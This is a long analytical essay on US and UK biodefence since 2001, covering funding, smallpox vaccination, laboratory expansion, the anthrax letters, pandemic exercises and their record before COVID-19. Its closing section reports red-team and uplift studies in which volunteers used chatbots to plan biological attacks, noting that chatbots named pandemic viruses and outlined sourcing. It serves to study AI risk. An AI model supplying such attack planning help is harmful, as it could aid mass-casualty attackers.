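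Biodefense funding jumped after the attacks of 2001. A White House chart, *HHS Biodefense Funding*, shows the health department's share rising from $294 million in 2001 to $2.9 billion in 2002 and about $4 billion a year from 2003 to 2005. In *Expanded Biodefense Role for the National Institutes of Health* (2002), Anthony Fauci, who directed the government's infectious disease institute, NIAID, described a proposed rise of $1.5 billion for 2003, the largest any of the national health institutes had ever received. The institute's account, *Emerging Infectious Diseases*, attributes the increase in funding to the September attacks and the anthrax letters. Leitenberg agrees that the September attacks were the main cause, which he calls a paradox because the hijackers used no biological agent. He is the exercises' most persistent critic, so he had little reason to play down their influence.

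The exercises may have had more effect on what the money bought. After a disaster, Congress tends to fund proposals that somebody has already written, and Dark Winter's players had presented theirs in July. In November 2001 the health department put Donald Henderson, who had founded the Johns Hopkins centre, in charge of its new preparedness office. Some of the exercise's apparent influence may therefore have come from the people behind it, who would have asked for much the same things without the exercise.

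### The smallpox stockpile and Project BioShield

The CDC ordered 40 million doses of new smallpox vaccine in September 2000, nine months before Dark Winter, so the exercise did not start the government's purchases, though it may have made them larger or quicker. In November 2001 the health department ordered another 155 million doses, and a manufacturer then found tens of millions of old doses in storage. By the end of 2002 officials said they had enough for every American in an emergency. Neither attack in 2001 involved smallpox, so something else must explain why the government bought so much. Besides the exercise, one possible reason is that intelligence agencies suspected that Iraq and North Korea held the virus.

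Drug companies had no commercial reason to develop treatments for diseases that hardly anyone catches. Under Project BioShield, which became law in July 2004, the government promised to buy such products if companies could make them. *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (Sell and Watson, 2013) reports that it set aside $5.6 billion for ten years. The first large contract, for $877 million of anthrax vaccine, went to a small firm called VaxGen. The government cancelled it in 2006 after VaxGen missed its deadlines. Congress then created an agency called BARDA to help companies through the later stages of development. *The pharmaceuticalisation of security* reports that the government had since added 11 new products to the national stockpile, but that people still debated whether BioShield had succeeded. The number of products cannot settle that debate because most of them have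 not been needed.

### Vaccinating health workers, 2002–03

In December 2002 President George W. Bush decided, as Ford had in 1976, to vaccinate people in advance rather than only stockpile the vaccine, although he said he had no information that an attack was imminent.

The plan began with the armed forces and about half a million hospital and public health workers. According to *Chemical or Biological Terrorist Attacks*, a study of hospital preparedness, officials then planned to vaccinate some 10 million health, emergency, police and military staff, and to offer the vaccine to the public in 2004. Civilian vaccinations started in January 2003. By the end of October, 37,901 civilians had volunteered, fewer than 8 per cent of the civilians in the first group, and the later phases never approached the planned scale.

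In 2005, Christine Casey and colleagues wrote in the medical journal *JAMA* that doctors had reported 822 adverse events among the civilian volunteers, 100 of them serious. These included 85 hospital admissions, ten life-threatening illnesses, two permanent disabilities and three deaths. The vaccine did not necessarily cause all of these, because some people in a group that size would have had heart attacks anyway. The 21 cases of inflammation of the heart or its lining are harder to explain that way. Doctors had not expected them from the historical record, and they occurred in about one in every 1,800 people. At that rate, vaccinating 10 million people would have produced about 5,500 cases. The armed forces found a lower rate, with 37 cases among roughly 450,000 people.

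Volunteers also took a financial risk, because Congress did not create a compensation scheme until April 2003, three months after the campaign began. Sell and Watson list $42 million for the scheme.

Whether the campaign was reasonable depended on the kind of attack expected and how likely it was. In January 2003 Samuel Bozzette and colleagues at RAND and other institutions reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that vaccinating health workers in advance would save lives on balance if the chance of an attack on a single building exceeded 22 per cent, or if the chance of a highly effective attack on airports exceeded 0.2 per cent. An Institute of Medicine committee concluded in 2005 that the government had never properly explained why it wanted the campaign, so volunteers could not tell which scenario officials had in mind or how likely they thought it was.

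In *Assessing the Threat of Bioterrorism*, Leitenberg argues that Dark Winter strongly influenced Vice-President Cheney, who saw the film of it, and the vaccination drive that followed. The influence is plausible, but the approaching war with Iraq explains the timing better, since Bush announced the campaign three months before the invasion and troops were vaccinated first.

### Do warnings attract attackers?

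Leitenberg's more serious charge is that talk of biological attacks gives terrorists the idea. An al-Qaeda message supports this. In late 2001 Alan Cullison of the *Wall Street Journal* bought two computers in Kabul that had apparently come from the office of Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief. One held a message to Atif dated 15 April 1999 from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy. Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed chemical and biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by often worrying in public about how easy they were to make.

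René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote the message at length in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*. Like Leitenberg, they suspect that al-Zawahiri was thinking of William Cohen, the US defence secretary, who went on television in November 1997 with a bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. But al-Zawahiri did not mention Cohen, and he was summarising a book he had been reading. He wrote two years before Dark Winter, so that exercise cannot have influenced him. Newspapers had covered the exercise of March 1998, but nothing connects him to it.

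George Tenet, who directed the CIA at the time, thought instead that al-Qaeda's interest began with Aum Shinrikyo's attack in 1995. Harmouch (2026) attributes it to a long-standing ambition of the group's leaders, and bin Laden had called acquiring such weapons a religious duty. These accounts do not rule out al-Zawahiri's. Leaders who already wanted to kill very large numbers of people may have learned from American officials that biological weapons looked like an easy way to do it.

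Al-Qaeda found biological weapons hard to make. Its project started with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. The first scientist failed to obtain a dangerous strain, and his successor had to abandon his laboratory when American forces arrived. American exaggeration seems to have increased the group's interest in these weapons while misleading it about how hard they were to make.

The record since then suggests that any attraction is weak. Peter Bergen, a journalist and terrorism researcher, reviews it in CTC Sentinel (2026) and finds crude chemical devices and failed attempts to make poisons, while terrorists killed far more people with guns and vehicles. Two decades of warnings about germs did not produce a wave of biological attacks, although we know little about groups that tried and gave up. If al-Zawahiri described his own motives accurately, the evidence shows that publicity was a cause of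 al-Qaeda's interest. Exercises may have had the same effect, but the evidence does not show that they did.

Bergen takes the present danger more seriously, partly because the warnings about AI and biological weapons now come from the heads of AI companies rather than politicians. But their warnings reach the same audience that Cohen's did. A company that announces its model outperforms virologists gives governments useful information, but may also tell a would-be attacker where to look.

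### More laboratories and more people

In December 2002 Richard Ebright, a chemist at Rutgers University, criticised the boom in biodefence research. He warned in Government Executive's *NIH seeks to sustain increased biological defense funding* that it would give many more institutions and people access to dangerous agents, making accidental and deliberate releases more likely.

Leitenberg estimates that before 2001 several hundred scientists worked with the most dangerous agents, in a few dozen laboratories at most. By August 2008 the government had authorised 14,797 people at 399 institutions. The comparison is rough, because nobody kept a full count before 2001 and the later figure may include technicians and support staff. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that no agency knew how many high-containment laboratories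 the country had or was responsible for assessing their combined risk. According to Leitenberg, a GAO official told Congress in 2009 that having more researchers would "inevitably" raise the risk of an attack by one of them.

If each authorised person had a one-in-a-million chance per year of releasing an agent on purpose, the yearly chance of a release would be 0.05 per cent with 500 people and about 1.5 per cent with 14,797. Since 2002 the government has checked the backgrounds of people who work with these agents, which should lower the chance for each person. But the checks would have to lower it about thirtyfold to offset the growth in the number of people.

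There is direct evidence of accidents that would not have happened without biodefence work. Researchers caught infections in laboratories in Boston and Texas. In 2015 the Defense Department admitted that an army site in Utah had been sending out live anthrax that its staff believed they had killed. It eventually traced shipments to nearly 200 laboratories. Nobody has traced an outbreak among the public to the laboratories built after 2001, so the evidence shows only that such an outbreak is possible. The government has also become more selective about registering institutions, and fewer than 250 held a registration by the early 2020s.

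Critics of the growth in laboratories can still support preparedness. In *Avoiding the Plague*, an assessment for a Washington defence think tank, Sherman (2007) accepted that the country needed some new laboratories but thought the planned expansion "may be excessive, wasteful and perhaps even dangerous". He also wanted the government to spend $1 billion to $5 billion more a year on biodefence, mainly to develop drugs.

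### The anthrax letters

The anthrax letters went to American journalists and senators in September and October 2001. In August 2008 the FBI named Bruce Ivins as the sender. He had worked on anthrax for 20 years at the army's biodefence institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and had killed himself a few days before the FBI's announcement, as prosecutors prepared to charge him.

Investigators had found that the spores in the letters shared rare genetic variants with those in a flask that Ivins looked after. They also pointed to the unexplained hours he had spent alone in his laboratory at night. The Justice Department suggested that his motive was to revive the anthrax vaccine programme he worked on, which was in trouble.

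If the FBI was right, this is the strongest evidence that preparing for an attack can cause one, because a defensive programme supplied the agent, the skill and perhaps the motive. A National Research Council committee reviewed the science in 2011 and found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask being the source, but that science alone could not establish where the spores came from. Even if they came from the flask, someone would have had to grow more of them before posting the letters. In 2014 the GAO also criticised how the FBI had validated its genetic tests. Neither body tried to decide whether Ivins was guilty, and no court ever tested the case against him. Biodefence was probably the cause of this attack, but the evidence does not prove it.

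The attack does not show that exercises or the spending boom create attackers, since the army's institute at Fort Detrick was decades older than Dark Winter, and the boom came after the letters and partly because of them. The letters do show what one trained insider can do, but people did not read them that way at first. O'Toole, one of Dark Winter's designers, wrote a memorandum arguing that al-Qaeda had sent them, and according to Leitenberg it circulated among senior officials. Leitenberg thinks Congress might have spent much less and supervised the laboratories more closely if it had known for certain that the spores came from an American professional or the government's own stocks. Supervision remained poor for years. In 2009 the institute reported finding 9,202 vials that were not listed in its records, although a 2002 law had required a full inventory.

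### Defensive work that looks offensive

Governments that want to defend against a weapon may build one to see how it works. From about 1997 the CIA ran a secret project called Clear Vision, in which it made and tested copies of a small Soviet bomb designed to spread germs. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning biologist who advised the agency, warned that the project might conflict with the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, and would look to outsiders like an offensive programme. According to Leitenberg's 2005 study, another adviser said that if American spies found the same project abroad, they would treat it as evidence of a weapons programme. The government went ahead over the objections of the State Department's legal adviser and left the project out of its annual declarations under the treaty.

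A similar dispute arose in 2004 over plans for a new Homeland Security laboratory, where scientists would study how attackers might make, store and disperse agents. Leitenberg and two other arms-control specialists argued that parts of the plan might amount to developing weapons, which the treaty forbids. A department official replied that defenders have to know how much material attackers would need and how they might deliver it.

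The fear is that other states will copy American defensive work and some will go further, leading to an arms race. Leitenberg reports that the number of national biodefence programmes rose from 13 in 1993 to 25 in 2007. This is at best a correlation with the American boom in biodefence, since about half the period came before the boom and other governments also knew about Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters. Biodefence programmes are also not weapons programmes, and Leitenberg reports that the official American estimate of the number of offensive programmes fell by about a third after 2001.

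A suspicious government can also misread peaceful work, or pretend to. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories, which had received American money to make them safer. The United Nations' disarmament chief said the organisation knew of no such programme. Secret projects like Clear Vision make these accusations easier to believe.

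Publishing dangerous discoveries from biodefence research could also help attackers. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (2014) notes that officials had identified only a handful of worrying experiments despite billions of dollars of new funding. Dangerous discoveries may be rare, or reviewers may seldom look for them.

### The cost to public health

In October 2004 Hillel Cohen, Robert Gould and Victor Sidel argued in the *American Journal of Public Health* that preparing for bioterrorism had damaged health even without an attack. They pointed to injuries from the smallpox vaccination campaign, which they said had also taken staff, buildings and money away from urgent needs.

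Leitenberg's figures show a shift in research grants towards biodefence. Between 1996 and 2000, NIAID made 33 grants for research on six bacteria that officials feared as weapons. Between 2001 and 2004 it made 497, while grants for work on other agents, including those that cause tuberculosis and AIDS, fell by 20 to 50 per cent over a similar period. In at least one case, officials took $233 million directly from existing infectious disease grants to pay for anthrax vaccine.

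The defenders reply that most of the money also served other purposes. Sell and Watson calculated that the government spent or budgeted $78.8 billion on civilian biodefence between 2001 and 2014, and that $64.9 billion of this went to programmes with wider goals, such as hospital readiness. They worked at the centre that had run Atlantic Storm, since renamed, and their $64.9 billion included any programme with another goal, however little it did towards that goal. Even so, the money helped public health laboratories. *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of these laboratories, reports that many of about 2,000 in America bought equipment, hired staff and began to operate around the clock, though it calls this surge brief. By 2014 the proposed federal grants to state and local health departments were 30 per cent below their 2002 level.

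Mpox, a milder relative of smallpox, is the best example supporting this reply. When it spread across the world in 2022, American laboratories already had a test for this family of viruses because they had prepared for smallpox. Doctors gave more than a million doses of a vaccine that the government had paid to develop for people who could not safely take the older smallpox vaccine, and American studies found that two doses cut the risk of illness by roughly two thirds or more. Sell and Watson had counted $120 million for an early version of this type of vaccine as spending on biodefence alone, so even money in their narrower category could have wider uses.

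The response also showed the weakness of a stockpile. Clinics ran short of vaccine in the first months because the government had let some 20 million doses expire, and most of the vaccine it still owned was in Denmark when the outbreak began. Mpox had been infecting people in central Africa for decades, but the Democratic Republic of Congo, the worst-affected country, received its first large delivery of vaccine only in September 2024. A programme designed around mpox might have sent vaccine there much earlier. The mpox response therefore shows that biodefence spending can help against natural disease, but not that it did more good than health departments would have done by spending the same money on their own priorities.

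### Budgets and rules since 2022

Biodefence spending continued after the alarm that prompted it had faded. *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (Watson and Watson, 2017) stresses that Presidents Bush and Obama both supported it. For the 2024 fiscal year, Congress gave about $1 billion to BARDA, $825 million to Project BioShield and $980 million to the national stockpile. Britain's 2023 biological security strategy cites government spending of about £1.5 billion a year.

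American support has since become less steady. Parts of the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, which Clade X's players had wanted Congress to renew in 2019, lapsed again in September 2023, and Congress had not renewed them two years later. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled 22 BARDA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million and proposed ending the main federal programme that prepares hospitals for emergencies.

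In May 2025 Trump also ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful, until officials had written stricter rules. Supporters of the order blame such research for the COVID-19 pandemic, whose origin remains in dispute. Their reasoning resembles Ebright's 2002 argument that work meant to protect people from an outbreak could also start one.

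## What exercises foresaw and missed before COVID-19

COVID-19 made it possible to compare exercises about natural pandemics with a real pandemic, which nobody has been able to do for exercises about large biological attacks. The British and American governments had each held a large pandemic exercise in the previous four years, and the Johns Hopkins center had held a smaller one, about a coronavirus, ten weeks before China reported the outbreak in Wuhan. Most of the problems that players listed turned up in 2020, as one would expect if exercises expose real weaknesses.

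### Crimson Contagion, August 2019

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran Crimson Contagion, directed by Robert Kadlec, from 13 to 16 August 2019. Staff from 19 federal departments, 12 states and 87 hospitals took part, many working from their real operations centres. In the scenario, described in HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), tourists in China caught a new strain of influenza and carried it home, and doctors first detected it in the United States in Chicago. The exercise picked up the story 47 days after that first US case. Forecasters in the scenario expected 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die. Recorded US deaths from COVID-19 passed 586,000 in May 2021.

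Many of the problems participants met in August reappeared the following spring:

| Finding in August 2019 | What happened in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Participants disagreed about whether HHS or FEMA was in charge. | HHS led the response until March, when the White House gave FEMA the job of coordinating it. |
| HHS would need more than $10 billion at once, and Congress could take two months to provide money. | Congress approved $8.3 billion in early March, more than six weeks after the first American case. |
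| The country made too few masks, syringes and drugs, and would have to compete for imports. | Hospitals reused masks, and states bid against one another for supplies. |
| States did not know how to ask for federal supplies or why officials refused their requests. | Governors complained publicly that they could not get what they had asked for. |
| States closed schools at different times, which caused confusion. | Nearly all states closed schools within about two weeks in March. |

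Some of these findings were easy to foresee, since any large epidemic will use up masks. The findings about money and authority were more specific. FEMA can pay other departments to help after a hurricane, but HHS had no similar power in a pandemic, and participants doubted that federal disaster law covered disease. President Trump settled that doubt in March 2020 by declaring a national emergency under the same law.

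Kadlec signed the report's covering letter on 9 December 2019, six weeks before the first American case. HHS restricted the report to people who needed to know and told them to keep it in a locked container. The public did not see it until the following autumn, after a freedom of information request. HuffPost, relaying an investigation by the *New York Times*, reported that the administration had done little about many of the lessons. Officials could not have built a mask industry in six weeks, but they could have decided who was in charge. HHS had also known about similar difficulties for longer, because it designed the exercise after noticing them in its responses to swine flu, Ebola and Zika.

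Crimson Contagion did not prepare officials for the failure of testing. In February 2020 the CDC sent out faulty test kits, and for several weeks American laboratories could test very few people while the virus spread unnoticed. The exercise's main findings mention diagnostic tests only as one of the supplies countries would compete for. Because the scenario began on day 47, participants never had to find the first cases.

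### Exercise Cygnus, October 2016

Exercise Cygnus, held in Britain from 18 to 20 October 2016, also started about seven weeks into an influenza pandemic. According to Public Health England's official report on the exercise, *Annex B* (2020), more than 950 people took part, including ministers and staff from the health service, local emergency partnerships and six prisons. In the scenario, the pandemic affected up to half the population and killed between 200,000 and 400,000 people, or 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of those affected. In March 2020 scientists at Imperial College London estimated that COVID-19 killed about 0.9 per cent of the people it infected, so the scenario's severity was realistic.

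The evaluators drew 22 lessons and concluded that Britain's plans and resources were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Some organisations had no written plans and relied on what staff remembered of swine flu in 2009. Demand for hospital care, social care and the handling of the dead exceeded what local services could provide. Hospitals intended to free beds by moving patients into care homes, but local officials doubted that the homes could look after them.

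In the spring of 2020, English hospitals discharged about 25,000 patients into care homes in a month without testing all of them for the virus. Thousands of residents died in outbreaks that spring, but it is hard to say how many of those deaths the discharges caused, because staff and visitors also brought the virus in. The hospitals came close to collapse, according to an inquiry report announced in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *News* (2026).

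A minister told Parliament that the government had accepted all 22 recommendations from Cygnus and acted on each (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 20th October 2020*, 2020). The Department of Health and Social Care's *Annex A* makes much the same claim. But Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the public inquiry into the pandemic, found a progress table showing that 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete in June 2020 (*Module 1 report*, 2024).

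Both accounts can be true, because officials can act on a lesson without finishing the work. They did finish a draft pandemic law, which Parliament adapted and passed within a week in March 2020 as the Coronavirus Act. They did less about other lessons. Officials responded to doubts about whether the health service could expand partly by holding another exercise, Pica, on family doctors in September 2018 (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2023). According to another Inquiry document, after Cygnus showed that nobody knew how the public would react, they reviewed dormant research contracts, including one for telephone surveys.

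The government gave most of the remaining work to a new body, the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, which was due to finish in early 2018. It missed that deadline and did not meet for a year from November 2018, while its staff prepared for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. Two ministers told the inquiry that these preparations had helped in the end, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff and learned more about its supply chains. Hallett accepted some benefits but pointed out that the board was already running late.

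Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the inquiry that hearing about Cygnus and the board had reassured him. He thought a "resourced structure" was dealing with the problems. The exercise seems to have made him less worried than he should have been, whereas critics usually accuse exercises of frightening officials.

Secrecy also limited what Cygnus could achieve. The government did not share the report with private care homes, which would have received patients from hospitals, so they could not learn from it. A leak to the *Guardian* made the report public in May 2020, as BreakingNews.ie's *UK was insufficiently prepared for pandemic, secret document reveals* (2020) describes.

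### Event 201, October 2019

Event 201, unlike the government exercises, was about a coronavirus. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security held it in New York on 18 October 2019 with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation. For three and a half hours, 15 players from business, government and public health discussed a virus that passed from bats to pigs and then to people on Brazilian farms. According to the center's *Event 201*, the designers based the virus largely on SARS, the coronavirus that killed about 800 people in 2002–03, but made it spread more easily from people with mild symptoms. The scenario ended after 18 months with 65 million people dead.

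The designers correctly anticipated the flood of false information and the mild cases that made COVID-19 much harder to control than SARS. They were too pessimistic about medicine. In their scenario, no vaccine could be ready in the first year, but Britain began vaccinating people against COVID-19 in December 2020. The fictional death toll was also much higher than the real one, which WHO estimates at about 15 million for 2020 and 2021.

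The organisers' seven recommendations included larger international stockpiles of vaccines and drugs, because countries might not want to share their own. Rich countries did buy up most of the early COVID-19 vaccine. The recommendation that governments keep travel and trade going has held up less well. The organisers described some past border restrictions and business closures as unjustified and driven by fear. In 2020 several countries that restricted travel early and quarantined new arrivals, such as Taiwan and New Zealand, had very few COVID-19 deaths. The organisers were right that such measures are expensive, but gave little weight to the possibility that the measures would work.

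The organisers issued the recommendations on 17 January 2020 (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2020), when the real outbreak had already begun, so nobody had time to act on them. No single organisation was responsible for following them up, because the exercise was meant to educate leaders and the public and did not test a particular plan.

### Did the exercises narrow expectations?

None of the three exercises let players try to stop the disease from spreading at the start. Crimson Contagion and Cygnus began too late for that, and in Event 201 the countries that controlled the virus at first all eventually failed. Assuming that containment would fail was reasonable for influenza, because an infected person typically passes it on within about three days, leaving health workers very little time to find and isolate contacts. The interval for the original strain of COVID-19 was five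 or six days, which gave them a better chance, although people could spread the virus before they felt ill. South Korea relied on rapid testing, tracing and isolation and recorded about 900 COVID-19 deaths in 2020, while Britain, with a population about a third larger, recorded more than 70,000.

Hallett concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". No exercise in any of its four nations had tested mass contact tracing, compulsory distancing or a lockdown. Exercise Alice, in February 2016, came closest. It simulated an outbreak of MERS, a deadly coronavirus that had spread through South Korean hospitals the year before, and the scenario had 50 cases and 650 contacts. Participants asked for a test that laboratories could scale up, a briefing on South Korea's methods, and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation at home. Officials never assigned these actions to anyone,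 and nobody wrote the briefing. Hallett also criticised officials for not considering Alice and Cygnus together. Doing so might have led them to ask how to slow a new disease that could cause a pandemic.

The exercises did not create the preference for influenza. Britain's 2011 pandemic strategy was about influenza, which had caused four pandemics since 1918, while no coronavirus was known to have caused one. Cygnus led ministers to think more widely for a while. At a February 2017 meeting about its results, they agreed that officials should study several kinds of pandemic, "more radical measures" to control transmission, and whether people in non-essential jobs should stay at home. Officials then left all three out of the readiness board's work plan.

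However, Cygnus did give the narrow strategy more authority. A large exercise that tests hospital beds and mortuaries creates more work on those things, and the people doing that work have less time to ask whether the disease could be stopped earlier. In Anderson's terms, Cygnus's players practised preparedness, coping with the aftermath of an event that they might have tried to prevent in a precautionary exercise.

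Event 201 shows that choosing the right virus is not enough. It also matters who takes part and what they do afterwards. Reuters reported in March 2020 that South Korean disease specialists had held a tabletop exercise the previous December about a family that caught an unexplained pneumonia on a trip to China. They worked out a method for identifying the unknown virus, and used it when the first suspected patients arrived a few weeks later. The exercise probably deserves only part of the credit, because South Korea had been rebuilding its laboratories and laws since the MERS outbreak. But the specialists who took part were the ones who would do the work, and they could change their methods without waiting for a minister's approval.

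### A score for preparedness

Six days after Event 201, the Johns Hopkins center and NTI published the first Global Health Security Index with the Economist Intelligence Unit. It gave 195 countries scores out of 100 for their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9, while South Korea came ninth and New Zealand 35th. In February 2020 President Trump held up a chart of the rankings at a press conference to reassure Americans. The compilers had warned that no country was fully prepared, and ranked the United States 175th for access to health care.

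In 2020 Najmul Haider and colleagues found that countries with higher scores on the Global Health Security Index had not detected COVID-19 faster or recorded fewer deaths, and Enoch Abbey and colleagues found that the index did not predict how well rich countries had responded.

Recorded deaths are a poor measure, though, because well-prepared countries record deaths more completely. Suppose two countries each lose 1,000 people per million. If the country with the better health system records 900 of those deaths and the other records 100, the first will seem to have done nine times worse. Rich countries also have older populations, and older people were more likely to die of COVID-19.

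Two later studies tried to correct for this and reached different conclusions. A large group in the *Lancet* in 2022 compared 177 countries and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and rates of infection or death among the infected. Infections were lower where people trusted their government and one another. Jorge Ledesma and colleagues (2023), some of whom had worked on the index, compared excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) after adjusting for age. They found that countries with higher scores had done better.

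The index may therefore help distinguish strong health systems from weak ones, but it did not predict well which of the strong ones would control the virus. It mostly measures whether a country has laboratories, laws and plans. The United States had more of these than almost any other country, but in 2020 its leaders disagreed about how to use them.

### Do exercises improve performance?

In 2017, Elena Skryabina and colleagues reviewed about sixty studies of health emergency exercises. Participants generally said that they knew more or felt more confident afterwards. The evidence is weak because much of it was self-reported soon after an exercise, and few studies could compare participants with similar people who had not taken part or follow them into a real emergency.

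Skryabina and colleagues later studied how health staff responded to the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing. Those who had taken part in exercises felt better prepared. This evidence is more relevant, but staff who feel prepared do not necessarily treat patients faster or better, and those who attend exercises may be more motivated to begin with.

COVID-19 made a better test possible. Twelve of the 50 American states took part in Crimson Contagion, and only eight of 42 local emergency partnerships took part in Cygnus. Researchers could compare how quickly participants and non-participants obtained protective equipment or opened extra beds. They would have to allow for the possibility that better-organised places are more willing to join an exercise. The comparison would show only whether practice helps local staff, while most of the problems described above needed action by national governments.

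British and American governments often failed at that stage. Hallett describes how the same problems, including testing, isolation and spare hospital capacity, recurred in British exercises between 2003 and 2016. Participants in Exercise Shipshape, held in June 2003 after SARS reached Britain, had already noted the importance of contact tracing, protective equipment and a strategy for care homes. Davis found the same repetition between Cold War exercises and those after 2001. A government learns nothing new about a gap by running another exercise when several have already found it.

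Hallett still favours exercises, despite their cost and the risk that designers will choose the wrong disaster. She recommends a UK-wide one at least every three years, covering everything from the first cases to several waves over a number of years, with outside experts as a red team to challenge the design. She also wants governments to publish a report within three months of each exercise and an action plan within six, naming who will do what. These documents would have exposed the lack of progress after Cygnus while there was still time to act. Ministers could still have refused to pay for more hospital beds, but they would have had to defend that decision.

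Two large exercises in 2025 covered more of a pandemic's early stages. In WHO's Exercise Polaris, in April, more than 350 emergency specialists from 15 countries shared information and coordinated their response to a fictional virus. In its announcement afterwards, WHO mainly praised their cooperation and said little about what went wrong. That autumn Britain held Exercise Pegasus, which ran in stages from the emergence of a disease onwards. Pegasus will test Hallett's advice about publishing action plans as well as the government's ability to respond.

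### Exercises as proof of a plot

In January 2020 people began to claim online that Event 201 had predicted COVID-19 or that its organisers had planned the pandemic. They pointed to the exercise's fictional coronavirus, the Gates Foundation's involvement, and the participation of George Gao, the head of China's disease control agency. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security replied in its *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020) that it had made no prediction and that its fictional virus differed from the real one.

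An exercise that NTI held for the Munich Security Conference in March 2021 also resembled a later outbreak. In its scenario, terrorists release an engineered monkeypox virus in a fictional country in the middle of May 2022. British officials announced the first case of the real international outbreak on 7 May 2022. But the fictional virus killed 271 million people, while the real one killed fewer than 200 in its first year. Monkeypox, now called mpox, was also an obvious choice for an exercise, since cases had been rising in Nigeria since 2017 and travellers had already carried it to Britain.

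Coincidences like these are likely because organisations hold new exercises every year and designers choose from a short list of diseases that worry experts. Sooner or later an outbreak will follow an exercise about the same kind of virus. The many exercises that no outbreak follows, such as Clade X, attract much less attention. The organisers of Event 201 also livestreamed it to the public, which would be odd if they were plotting a pandemic.

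Scholars who say that exercises produce threats are making a different claim from the conspiracy theory. Lakoff's account of how Dark Winter made bioterrorism a matter for government would be just as true if the organisers were honest and the danger real. The conspiracy theory requires evidence that somebody released a virus, and nobody has produced any that links the organisers of either exercise to an outbreak.

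Some admirers of Event 201 made a milder version of the conspiracy theorists' mistake, giving its story more credit as a forecast than its designers had claimed for it. Axios' *We should have seen the coronavirus coming* (2020) cites the exercise in arguing that the pandemic was "utterly predictable". Experts had warned for years that a pandemic would come, but the exercise could not have shown when it would come or which virus would cause it.

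Whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory is disputed. If investigators found that it did, critics of risky research would have a much stronger case, including against any research that governments had funded in the name of preparedness. They would still need separate evidence to blame the pandemic on Event 201, the tabletop exercise held in a New York hotel.

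## Red-team and uplift studies of AI and biological weapons

Since 2023, researchers have run another kind of simulated biological attack, in which volunteers use an AI system to plan an attack or practise part of the laboratory work. Like Dark Winter's designers, the researchers choose who plays the attacker, what the task is and what counts as success. But in most of these studies, a second group attempts the same task without AI, so the researchers can measure how much the AI helped. If 10 out of 100 people succeed with the internet alone and 15 out of 100 succeed with the internet and a chatbot, the uplift is 1.5-fold, or five percentage points.

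### An hour in a classroom, 2023

The best-known early study, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023), had no control group. In an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), three groups of three or four students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots, including OpenAI's GPT-4, how somebody might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four viruses, outlined how scientists recreate a virus from its genetic sequence, and suggested where an amateur might find materials and skilled help. Soice and colleagues concluded that LLMs would make viruses capable of causing a pandemic "widely accessible" as soon as scientists had credibly identified them.

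The exercise could not show what the chatbots added, because the students could also use search engines and nobody attempted the task with a search engine alone. The students had also heard experts talk about deliberate pandemics, so they knew roughly what to ask. The evidence was what each group reported at the end of the hour, and no specialist assessed the plans. Soice and colleagues admitted much of this, calling the study a qualitative classroom exercise and writing that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert to a pandemic.

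Like the MIT exercise, Dark Winter was run once, without a comparison, and written up to prompt action. The organisers of both had remedies to propose. Kevin Esvelt, who conceived the MIT exercise, worked with SecureBio, which later tested OpenAI's o3 model, and with SecureDNA, a foundation that provides software for screening orders of synthetic DNA. One of the paper's main recommendations was that all DNA suppliers screen their orders. Screening is sensible with or without chatbots, but the exercise added little to the case for it.

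### Written plans, 2024 and 2025

All the players in a RAND study published in January 2024 were attackers, a role that Dark Winter had left out. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), which reports the study, cites Herman Kahn's work on nuclear war as a precedent for investigating dire possibilities. Mouton, Lucas and Guest assigned 15 teams of three researchers, called cells, to four scenarios. The attackers were a cult that wanted a global catastrophe, a domestic terrorist group, a faction trying to destabilise a region, and a private military company preparing the ground for another country's army.

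Each cell had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per member, to write a plan of attack. For each scenario, one cell had only the internet, and two others each had the internet and a different LLM. Four specialists in biology and four in security then marked the plans from 1 to 9, once for biological feasibility and once for operational feasibility. Mouton and colleagues combined the two marks by taking the square root of their product, which suits the subject because an attack needs both kinds of feasibility. A plan marked 9 for biology and 1 for operations would score 3, compared with 5 under an ordinary average.

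The cells with one LLM scored 0.12 points higher than the cells with only the internet, and those with the other LLM scored 0.56 points lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack lay beyond what the LLMs of summer 2023 could help with. The main comparison had only four cells in each group, so it could have detected only a very large effect. If scores within a group typically varied by about a point, the two groups would have to differ by about 1.7 points for the difference to be significant.

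RAND also recruited three extra cells, all with access to LLMs. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or LLMs, and their plans ranked last and third from last. The third was highly experienced with LLMs and scored almost twice as high as the comparable cells, according to Walsh (2024) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The RAND researchers inferred that a team's make-up mattered more than access to an LLM. That is plausible, but three cells are too few to establish it.

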